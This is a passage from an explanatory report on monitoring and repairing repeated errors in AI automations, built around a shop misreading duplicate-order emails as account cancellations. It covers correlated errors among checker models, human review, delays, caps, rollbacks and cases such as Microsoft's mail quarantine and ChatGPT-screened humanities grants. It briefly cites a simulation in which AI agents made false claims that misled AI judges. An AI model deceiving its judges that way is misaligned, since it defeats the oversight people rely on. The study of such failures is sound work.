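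But most changes in an inbox are harmless. Before Christmas, many more customers ask about delivery dates, and the model may read all those emails correctly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that standard tests for changed inputs raise false alarms in such cases. Its method, D3M, tracks disagreement between models instead of measuring the change itself, and is proven to detect harmful changes under certain assumptions. At the shop, D3M would miss the misreading of "cancel" if all the models took the word to mean closing an account, because they would not disagree.

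*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) summarises two other recent methods that try to separate harmful from harmless changes. One, by Amoukou and colleagues, trains a second program to estimate the main model's errors and raises an alarm when the estimated errors increase. The other, by Prinster and colleagues, adapts to mild changes as they happen and reacts quickly to severe ones. The first might fail at the shop because the error-estimating program learns from past cases, and the model had correctly read every short email about cancelling before the fault.

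*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates performance more directly, by reproducing the observed change in a set of data with known answers and measuring how well the model does there. Doing this properly requires knowing what caused the change. Suppose many more of the shop's emails arrive without an order number. This could be because more new customers are writing, or because a broken web form is deleting the numbers. The inbox looks the same either way, but the effect on the model may differ, and only the form can be repaired. In tests on real data with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of cause generally gave better estimates of both the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it.

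This seems useful for deciding which faults to fix first. But the shop could reproduce a surge of duplicate-order emails only if it already had some with the correct label, so the method has the same limitation as known-answer items.

Comparing texts cannot detect concept drift, which is a change in the relationship between the text and the right answer. If customers used to write "please cancel it" about their accounts and now write the same words about their kettles, the correct label has changed even though the text has not. Naveed and colleagues found that only two of their 94 sources covered monitoring for concept drift.

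### A misreading present from the first day

Charts and input tests compare the present with the past, so they can only show that something has changed. Suppose the website fault had already existed when the shop switched on its automation. The automation would have labelled 40 emails a day as account cancellations from the start. The shop would have taken 40 as normal and set its limits around it, and the chart would have raised no alert for as long as the fault lasted. The rates of corrections and reopened accounts would have looked equally steady.

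The automated survivor benefits decisions seem to have had incomplete evidence lists almost from the start, so a chart of that defect would probably have been a flat line near 100%.

Only comparing the output with the truth can reveal such an error. Known-answer items can do this if they include the right kind of email, and reconciliation can if somebody looks at the level as well as the changes and asks why a third of the customers marked as wanting to leave are still waiting for a parcel. To catch kinds of error that nobody has thought of, the shop depends on people who read a sample of emails.

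If employees sorted the emails before the automation took over, the shop can compare the model's counts with theirs. A jump from 30 cancellations a day to 40 in the week of the switch would be worth investigating. The shop should base its first limits on the employees' counts, unless the employees made the same mistake.

### What organisations do in practice

The available surveys suggest that many organisations do little of this systematically. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build AI agents between July and October 2025 and received answers about 86 systems in regular or trial use. Only 31 answered the question about how they evaluate their systems, so the figure of 74% for human checking, which others have quoted as a share of all 86, really means 23 of 31. About half used a second model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. (Respondents could choose several methods.)

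Known-answer sets were less common. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on testing versions against each other with real users, on feedback and on monitoring. The sample is small, and agents do more varied work than sorting emails, so the numbers are only a rough guide to ordinary company automations.

*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies with AI products. In 70% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging whether the product worked. 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. A company in that position also can't easily tell whether an update has introduced a new misreading.

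Companies that want to buy a monitoring tool have plenty of choice but little evidence to guide them. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had been tested only offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine had been evaluated in a live system. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, which includes language models, and much of it is vendors' own claims.

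Official guidance doesn't fill the gap yet. The experts Rao and colleagues consulted were still asking how often to monitor, what baseline to use and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Correct answers for comparison are often late, expensive or missing. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does much of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the setup, investigation of alarms and response. One workshop participant said it was often unclear what the plan was once an anomaly was found.

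## Can a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

A survey by Pan and colleagues found that many companies use one AI model to check another. A model can read every email, while the shop's staff have time for perhaps 25 a day. Using a model is also cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several models on the same 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Jev made them all for 6 cents in 29 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most expensive of the three ordinary language models in the main comparison, cost about $20. At these prices, the shop could check all 500 of its daily emails for a couple of dollars at most.

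The shop's ten misreadings would still get through if the second model read "cancel" the same way as the first.

### What a second reading is worth

Suppose two models each misread 2% of 500 emails a day. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, which is one email every five days. If they misread exactly the same emails, the checker approves ten wrong labels a day.

For cases in between, let p be each model's error rate and ρ the correlation between the two models' errors on the same email:

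**chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong label, so that nothing looks amiss.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Emails both get wrong | Errors the checker misses, out of ten a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 2.2 |
| 0.56 | 1.14% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2% | 10 |

The last column gives averages, but the real outcome would be more extreme because the ten duplicate-order emails are so alike that the checker will probably also read them all the same way. If it does, a correlation of 0.56 means roughly a 57% chance that it approves all ten, day after day, and a 43% chance that it stops them all.

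### How often models make the same mistake

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the figure of 0.56 by having GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three models, each from a different company, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Using a checker from another company seems to help little. Among six leading models, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40).

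*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of the question. It compares 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
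| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, mostly ten options | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM, four options | 60% | 33.3% |

The random baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. This is rarely true, so some of the excess over the baseline simply reflects well-written questions with tempting wrong options. The shop still has a problem, because "account cancellation" is the tempting option there and a second model could choose it too.

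Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. They found the same link between accuracy and shared errors in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. If a company upgrades both its model and its checker, the model may therefore make fewer errors, but the checker may miss a larger proportion of them.

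Kim and colleagues also used strong models to grade weaker ones. Each judge overstated the weaker models' accuracy because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Counting the checker's objections would probably underestimate the shop's error rate for the same reason.

A different model finds some errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

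### Letting several models vote

If two models aren't enough, the shop could ask 15 and take the most common answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tried this on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the 15 models had made errors independently at their actual rates, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

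On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. For all but five of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but counting votes doesn't show which model is right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested voting on a task closer to sorting emails. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. With k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

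**effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

The term in brackets also appears in the variance formula for similar emails. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the vote did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even unanimity was weak evidence. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. (A third of the pairs were ones that people disagreed about a lot, so these error rates are much higher than the shop's.)

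Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely downloadable ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effectively independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Three leading models from different companies scored higher, at 93.3%, without the small ones, but the mixed group did best on a second, harder dataset.

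### Do these results apply to emails?

The rates above can't be applied directly to an inbox, because an exam question tests what a model knows, while an email usually contains most of what the model needs. But as in an exam, the model step chooses from a fixed list that can include a tempting wrong answer. Of the five questions that all 15 models missed in the Colombian study, two had "none" or "both" as the correct answer, and the models tended to choose a plausible specific option instead. The shop's model might do the same if "order change" were missing from its list.

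Different models mostly agree on straightforward customer messages. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) had one model write and label 322 messages for a billing, a technical and an "other" department. A model from a different company gave the same label to 97.2% of them. Agreement was about 99% for billing and technical messages but 92% for "other", the least clearly defined category. However, none of the messages came from real customers, and the researchers dropped any that the first model labelled differently on a second reading. This removes many of the awkward emails a shop would want checked.

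Rao and Callison-Burch's evidence is more worrying because they compared the models with human judgments. They tested ordinary language models on the cases where Jev had made its most confident errors. These models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

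The researchers also calculated what would happen if the first model passed its least confident cases to a second one. Even with the best possible confidence threshold, chosen using the correct answers, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Some of the shared "errors" may come from unwritten conventions that only the human raters knew.

*DTScribe* (2026) reports that adding a model judge to data extraction raised average accuracy by about 2% and processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds. The extra time would hardly matter for email, but the gain is small. None of these studies used a real company's inbox, so it is unknown what share of the shop's misreadings a second model would repeat.

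### Giving the checker different information

A second model is more likely to disagree with the first for a good reason if it can see information the first couldn't. Giving the checker such information is the remedy with the best experimental support. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three models to find unsupported statements in AI-written text, with and without the source material. Each model's score was the average of the share of faulty statements it flagged and the share of sound ones it left alone, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Although the models' prices differed more than tenfold, every model with the source scored far higher than any model without it.

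In a separate comparison, telling the judge what requirements the text had to meet reduced false alarms more than any other addition. This is a good reason to tell the shop's checker the staff's unwritten rules about labels.

Both of the shop's models already see the email, so the useful addition is the customer's order history. A request to "cancel the second one" is easy to understand if the history shows two identical kettle orders placed a minute apart. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 24 decisions by AI judges in a simulation of companies exchanging emails. In each, a false claim had settled the verdict, and the falsehood could be detected only by checking the email against the simulation's own records.

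Extra information can also make a checker worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave models answers that cited an outdated internet standard, along with summaries of the old standard and its replacement. Out of 24 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17. They then added a line from an official-looking register that had lost the entry for the replacement and so listed the old standard as still in force. With that line added, Gemini caught one, and GPT-5.5 and Claude caught nine each.

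A warning that the register might be incomplete restored most of these catches, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid. A note the first model wrote in the customer's record, such as "asked to leave", could mislead the shop's checker in the same way.

### Asking the checker a different question

The shop could ask the checker what would make the first model's label wrong, rather than asking it again which label fits the email. That might lead it to check exactly what the customer wants to cancel. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

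Rewording the task has not helped much so far. Hossain and colleagues had five small models each judge the same cases twice, once by choosing the better answer directly and once by scoring both answers first. On their main dataset, errors were just as correlated across the two methods as within each. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies of one model different strategies for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but this didn't improve the results of voting. In both studies, though, the models were looking for the right answer rather than checking someone else's for faults.

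*LinAlg-Bench* (2026) describes a checker closer to what the shop needs. One call to Gemini assigns a category to a mathematical error. A second call receives the category and a question written for it, but not the first call's reasoning. It then confirms the category, corrects it or flags it for review. For the shop's account cancellation emails, the question might be "Does the customer say they no longer want an account?" The shop could test this on emails whose correct answers it already knows before relying on it.

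Another option is to hide the first label from the checker so that it can't simply agree with it. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model made approval decisions with the help of past cases, a quarter of which had deliberately been given wrong outcomes. A second model decided the past cases again without seeing their outcomes, and its decisions replaced the original ones. This reduced the influence of the wrong outcomes by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the 70% target, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

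### Fixed rules and an automated observer

Fixed rules make mistakes too, but often different ones. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) compared ways of grading a text's relevance to a search. A trained classifier tended to grade too high, while fixed programs written without labelled examples missed relevant texts. Kumar and colleagues also tested a small program that judges only whether one statement follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors in text based closely on a source, slightly more than a language model did, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It was barely better than chance on summaries that reworded the source.

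The observer that Wu built after studying the personal assistant's silent failures combines fixed rules with a language model. Every morning, it applies five rules to the texts the assistant has produced. One checks for error codes in a digest, and another for the same filler sentence repeated three or more times. If a rule matches, a language model reads the text and must quote the faulty passage. The software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text word for word. Wu added this requirement because an early version read only the first 2,000 characters of a document and wrongly reported that the document was cut off.

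Tested alone, the rules caught all six examples of known faults and flagged none of the four sound texts, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of fault. To check that each rule had an effect, Wu switched them off one at a time and confirmed that the matching fault then got through.

Wu then ran the observer in a trial mode, where it recorded its verdicts without acting on them. On its first run, the rule against repeated filler flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The checker itself had made a repeated error, which would have caused false alarms every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm.

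The observer went live in late July 2026 and raised no alarms over the 12 days that counted towards the live test. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of alarms that are justified, as undefined. There may have been no mistakes to find, or the observer may have missed them.

Later events suggest that the observer misses new kinds of fault. By 5 October, it had completed another 56 recorded runs without an alarm. Yet on 18 August, Wu noticed that a nightly digest contained an invented reliability rating for one source and too high a rating for another. None of the five rules covered these errors, so Wu added a sixth. The observer itself also failed silently ten times up to the end of the live test. In one case, the setting meant to turn on live mode never reached the program, which Wu discovered only by checking before the switch.

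### Sending disagreements to a person

When errors are rare, most of a checker's objections may be wrong, so it is risky for the automation to accept the second model's answer whenever the two disagree. Suppose the shop's checker catches all ten misreadings and also objects to 5% of the 490 correct labels. It would then raise about 25 false alarms a day alongside the ten correct ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, found that model checkers cost about 100 times as much as rule-based ones. It recommends model checkers mainly where errors are common or where people review the objections afterwards.

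In *Peerify* (2026), two models labelled 1,600 claims about scientific peer reviews and disagreed on 41% of them. A person then settled each disagreement without knowing which model had given which label. GPT-5-mini was right in about 49% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 41%, and neither in roughly 10%. Automatically trusting either model would therefore have been wrong in about half of the disagreements or more.

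The most complete test in real work comes from banking. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a system that sorted 30,233 trade-finance documents into 80 categories, many of them nearly synonymous. The system first compares each document with similar ones on file. If the match is clear, it applies their label. Otherwise, a language model reads the document together with the similar examples, the category descriptions and, for categories that are often confused, words that tell them apart. If the model is still unsure, or picks a category that none of the examples belong to, a person decides. The system files each correction as an example for later documents.

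People corrected 1,945 documents, or 6.4%, which took one reviewer about six working days. Accuracy on a separate set of test documents was 92.7%, compared with 82.4% for a language model working alone. The method combines several of the remedies above, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

People's corrections did very little for rare documents. The score for the 38 rarest categories rose only from 0.695 to 0.701, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and wrongly included documents. The middle group improved from 0.836 to 0.904. By the end, the system accepted about 62% of documents at the first step, without a second check.

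A person who reviews only disagreements and doubtful cases will never see an error that both models make confidently. So the shop should draw part of its daily sample at random from the account cancellations that both models agree on.

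## How is a repeated error stopped and put right?

Even with good checks and alarms, the shop may take several days to notice that it is closing the wrong accounts, and ten more customers lose theirs each day until then. The shop can reduce this damage in advance by limiting what the automation does with a label. These limits work even if the model keeps misreading every email about a duplicate order.

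### Waiting a day before closing an account

The automation could wait a day between reading an email and closing the account. It would immediately tell the customer that the account will close tomorrow, and include a link to stop it. A link is safer than asking for a reply, because the same model would read "No, don't cancel my account" and might misread that too.

Suppose staff discover the fault at the end of the fourth day, about when a sensitive chart of label counts would show it. Without a delay, the shop has closed 40 accounts by mistake. With a delay, the ten from the fourth day are still open. If one in five of the other 30 customers used the link, the same share assumed earlier for complaints, the shop has wrongly closed 24.

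A delay helps much more when an alarm goes off quickly. Comparing closures with undelivered orders would reveal the fault on its first day, while all ten accounts were still open. If somebody acted on the alarm before the next morning, no customer would lose an account.

The 30 customers a day who do want to leave would wait a little longer, which hardly matters. Where a delay would do harm, the shop can make the action easy to undo instead. For example, the software could suspend an account for 30 days, with the order history and saved details intact, before deleting anything.

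### Caps and automatic stops

A cap limits how often the automation may take an action in a day. If the shop sets it at 35 account closures, the automation holds any further cancellation emails for a person. Normally it holds about one email every two days. During the fault, it holds about six a day, a quarter of them misread.

This alone saves only one or two accounts a day, but somebody now reads the held emails. Each day, there is about a 59% chance that they include a duplicate order. If the reader recognises the mistake, staff find the fault in 1.7 days on average, after about 15 wrong closures.

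A cap helps most when errors arrive in bulk. If the automation works through a backlog of 200 duplicate-order emails and 30 ordinary cancellations in one afternoon, it wrongly closes about 30 accounts with the cap instead of 200. A cap is much less useful when a fault adds only a few emails to a busy label. If a label receives 200 emails a day, the count often varies by more than ten anyway.

An automatic stop switches an action off when a warning sign crosses a limit. The shop could stop all closures as soon as a ninth account with an undelivered order comes up for closure on the same day. Normally about three come up each day, so a false alarm would happen roughly every nine months. During the fault, 13 come up each day, ten of them by mistake, so the automation would wrongly close about six accounts before it stopped.

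| Safeguard | When staff find the fault | Accounts wrongly closed by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 4 | 40 |
| One-day delay | Day 4 | 24 |
| Cap of 35 closures a day | After 1.7 days on average | 15 |
| Automatic stop at the ninth undelivered order | Day 1 | 6 |
| The same stop with a one-day delay | Day 1 | 0 |

The stop should affect only account closures, so that the other 460 emails continue as usual. Staff would then handle about 40 cancellations a day by hand. At 48 seconds each, that takes about half an hour, so the shop can leave the stop in place until somebody has found the cause.

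### Trying a change on a few emails first

When the shop changes the model or its instruction, it can use the new version for only 5% of emails at first, or 25 a day, which is as many as staff might read in a daily sample anyway. If the new version misread duplicate orders, staff who read all 25 would find out in 2.5 days on average, after about one account had been wrongly closed. If the new version handled every email and staff checked 25 a day at random, they would take just as long to find out, and about 25 customers would have lost their accounts by then.

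A gradual release can't prevent the fault in the running example, which began with the shop's website. It can also miss a weakness that matters only under unusual conditions. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes a change that introduced a defect into Microsoft's network software in July 2026. The change reached systems worldwide over several weeks, and the defect had no visible effect for more than three months. On 12 November, a shift in traffic helped trigger the defect, and many customers lost access to their email for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier.

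That was a technical error rather than a misreading, but an instruction can also have a hidden weakness, so the shop should keep the previous version ready after the trial period ends.

Repairs can also be slow to spread. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, an urgent fix in a separate Microsoft incident took five to six days to reach all systems. The company now wants urgent security fixes to reach them all within an hour of detection. This is much easier for a small shop, as long as somebody knows how to switch every email back to the old version at once.

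### A week of quarantined email at Microsoft

Instead of discarding emails, an automation can quarantine them, keeping them out of the recipient's normal view until somebody releases or deletes them. An error in February 2026 at Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, shows how much quarantine helps and what its limits are.

Microsoft had updated a rule that examines links in emails so that it would catch more sophisticated phishing (fraudulent email meant to steal passwords or money). The new rule also quarantined legitimate messages. The times below come from status updates collected in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) and from Microsoft's closing alert, *EX1227432* (2026).

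| Time (UTC) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5 February, 00:26 | The incident begins |
| 5 February, 15:32 | Microsoft is reviewing information from its support team |
| 5 February, 17:36 | It has put the affected links on a list of allowed ones |
| 6 February, 05:04 | It expects new messages to get through |
| 7 February, 02:22 | Some customers report newly quarantined messages |
| 9 February, 23:34 | A problem with unblocking links holds up the release of messages |
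| 12 February, 00:31 | Microsoft confirms that the rule is catching no more messages |
| 12 February, 14:00 | The incident ends |

The error had been running for about 15 hours when Microsoft posted the first of these updates. The company was then relying on information from support, so customers had probably noticed the problem themselves.

Microsoft identified the links as the problem two hours later, but its first repair covered only links it already knew about. More customers reported trouble less than a day after Microsoft expected new messages to get through. Its updates describe unblocking links but do not mention withdrawing the rule.

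Customers could do little to correct the error themselves. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that the filter's verdict overrode most of their settings for trusted senders. Their administrators could release messages by hand, but this was slow. The article said Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers were affected.

The filter had kept the messages, so Microsoft could eventually deliver them. According to the closing alert, users could expect all the messages quarantined in the incident to have arrived. Deleted messages would have been much harder to recover. Even so, an invoice or a contract offer may be useless if it arrives a week late.

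### Going back to the previous version

Microsoft repaired an earlier incident differently. From 25 April 2025, Exchange Online wrongly treated many emails from Gmail accounts as spam. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a machine-learning model had flagged legitimate messages because they resembled those used in spam attacks.

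The error did not happen every time. In a post on Microsoft's forum, *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, a user described sending the same email to two people. One received it, and the other's copy went to quarantine. Someone who tested the filter with a single message could easily have concluded that it was working.

By 1 May, Microsoft had returned the model to its last working version, according to Borncity's *Exchange Online* (2025). This removed the cause for all similar emails at once, so nobody had to list the affected senders or links. The fix still took about six days, only slightly less than in the 2026 incident. Returning to an older version also lets more spam through if the newer one caught spam that the older one misses.

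Going back to the old version wouldn't fix the shop's duplicate-order fault, because that version would misread the emails too. The shop has to stop the closures and write a better instruction.

### How to repair the damage

Stopping the error doesn't help the customers it has already affected. Suppose the shop discovers the fault after a week. It has wrongly closed 70 accounts, but if one customer in five complained, it has heard from only 14 people. A full repair has six steps:

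1. **Stop the action.** Staff take over account closures while the rest of the automation continues.
2. **Find every affected item.** The shop closed 280 accounts that week. Reading all 280 emails takes just under four hours, compared with about 47 hours for the whole inbox. Staff should also read some from before the first complaint, because the fault may have started earlier than anyone thinks.
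3. **Read the items again and act on the differences.** Once the instruction is better, the shop can run the old emails through the model step alone and have a person check the new labels. Running them through the whole automation could send a second confirmation or pay a refund twice. The right action may also have changed. If the second kettle has already arrived, the customer needs a way to return it.
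4. **Correct the stored records.** Staff delete notes such as "asked to leave" and any rules, saved examples or training data based on the wrong label. They do this before restarting the automation. They also correct the monthly count of departing customers.
5. **Tell the people affected.** This includes the 56 who never complained. They need to know what happened, what the shop has already put right and what they still have to do. ICE, for example, had to call its misplaced recruits back to the academy.
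6. **Add the case to the tests.** Several differently worded duplicate-order emails join the known-answer items, and the new version has to read them all correctly before the automation closes accounts again.

Step 2 is difficult because the model may also have put some duplicate-order emails under other labels. Searching for "second one" would miss emails that word the problem differently. The shop's order records are a better starting point because they show every customer who bought two identical kettles within a few minutes, regardless of what the customer wrote or how the model classified it.

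All this is possible only if the automation keeps a log of each run:

| What the log contains | What the shop can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The email and anything else the model received | Read the item again under the same conditions |
| The label and any confidence score | List every item with the suspect label |
| The versions of the model and the instruction | Find out whether a change caused the error, and which items it touched |
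| Each action, with its time and the record it changed | Undo the action |

The instruction's version is easy to leave out of the log. If the log records only "account cancellation", and somebody has edited the instruction twice that month, nobody can tell which emails the faulty wording affected. The shop also has to keep the log for longer than a fault is likely to stay hidden, but it shouldn't keep it forever, because the log contains customers' personal data.

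### The burial claims that the correction missed

The US Department of Veterans Affairs carried out a repair like this on a large scale. Besides survivor benefits, it pays towards veterans' funerals, with separate payments for the burial, the grave and the transport of the body. Its automation can decide claims for the first two, but is supposed to pass transport claims to staff because it can't check an itemised funeral bill.

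A law signed in January 2021 entitled more families to transport payments from 5 January 2023. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) describes how the department fell behind in updating its automation. The office responsible for the automation requested an update in August 2022, but both it and the department's lawyers had overlooked the law's full scope. The lawyers noticed the oversight in March 2023. That month's quality report also showed errors in nine of the 45 claims checked.

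But the automation kept denying valid claims until August, when an update began sending possible transport claims to staff. Stopping the automation for that one payment would have had the same effect, and if the department had been able to do so in March, it could have prevented five months of wrong denials.

Without waiting for families to complain, the department identified about 5,600 claims, processed between 5 January and the August update, in which it might have wrongly denied transport costs. Staff in Philadelphia re-examined them and finished in February 2024. The inspectors later reviewed a sample of 150 automated claims from January 2023 to March 2024 and estimated that staff had corrected a wrong denial in about 4,000 of the 12,500 claims in that period.

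But the inspectors also estimated that in about 1,300 claims, families had never received the transport money they were owed, a total of about $743,000, or roughly $570 per claim. In one case, a veteran's child left the transport question blank but enclosed a bill showing $495 in transport costs. In June 2023, the automation paid the burial allowance but neither paid for transport nor passed the claim to staff. The department corrected this in January 2025, after the inspectors pointed it out.

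This claim dates from the period that the department re-examined, so its search may have been too narrow. The department was looking for wrong denials and may have missed a claim on which the automation had made no transport decision. Some of the other unpaid claims may date from after the August update.

The figure of 1,300 is an estimate, so the inspectors had names for only a small share of the 1,300. The department corrected the errors the inspectors had identified, but neither of the audit's two recommendations was to search for the rest.

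In about 900 other claims, the right answer was unclear. The families had ticked "no" when asked whether they were responsible for transport costs, but had enclosed a bill showing them. One section of the department's manual allowed payment and another required a denial. The department told the inspectors that these denials were correct, then advised its own staff in December 2024 that such families could be eligible. An organisation has to settle questions like this before it can reprocess the affected items.

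In another fault, the automation made no decision on transport in about 4,700 claims, so the letters to the families didn't mention one. Staff found the fault in August 2022, and quality reports described it that October and again a year later, but it still hadn't been repaired in December 2024. The office competes with others for the IT department's time, and managers decide each quarter which changes come first.

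### Humanities grants and a court order

Sometimes an organisation reverses its decisions only when a court orders it to. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds research and education in subjects such as history and literature, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE, the cost-cutting group that had also screened the veterans' contracts, directed the process.

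One of its staff, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). ACLS (2026), an association of scholarly organisations that sued over the terminations, lists the evidence. Fox submitted short descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He didn't tell the model what he meant by DEI.

ChatGPT answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings. It is debatable how many such answers were misreadings, since the wording "relate at all" makes a yes likely. The instruction was poor, and Fox and a colleague never looked at the grant applications.

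The agency's acting head, Michael McDonald, objected and asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI. Fox and the colleague refused. McDonald later testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was involved.

On 7 May 2026, a federal court declared all the terminations unlawful. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that they violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the DEI labels were correct, so the terminations would have been unlawful even if the model had been perfectly accurate.

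The remedy covers everyone the process affected. The Authors Guild, a writers' association, sued on behalf of all the roughly 1,400 grant recipients. Judge McMahon allowed this because the same centralised process had ended all the grants within days. The government has to withdraw every termination notice and tell each recipient about the ruling in writing.

The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as restoring funding, but the order doesn't require immediate payment and came 13 months after the terminations. One scholar had expected a stipend for research in the summer of 2025, and another had already lost a fellowship that depended on the money.

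### What the law requires

Many legal duties to correct errors don't mention AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs must decide a family's transport claim and notify the family of its decision, whether an employee or an automation handles the claim.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018 and covers almost any automation that handles personal data. Organisations must take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data without delay. They must also tell anyone they have passed the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A shop in the EU would therefore have to remove a note falsely recording that a customer had asked to leave. People also have rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, including, in many cases, the right to have a person intervene. Closing an ordinary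 shop account may not be significant enough for these rights to apply.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Organisations that use one must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. The supplier must correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, so organisations need to check which date applies. Sorting a shop's emails is not on the high-risk list. The Act doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it may not cover some automations that repeat errors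 in the same way.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on significant decisions made by software alone, with the main changes taking effect in February 2026. Organisations must still correct inaccurate personal data, tell people about such decisions, let them contest the outcome and provide human intervention.

The United States has no general federal law of this kind for private companies. Some industries have their own rules. Credit reporting agencies, for example, must investigate information that a consumer disputes, usually within 30 days. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to keep monitoring AI, have people oversee it and offer a way to appeal when it is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people. Agencies had a year to comply. The memorandum doesn't apply to a private shop, whose customers would have to rely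 mainly on contract and consumer law.
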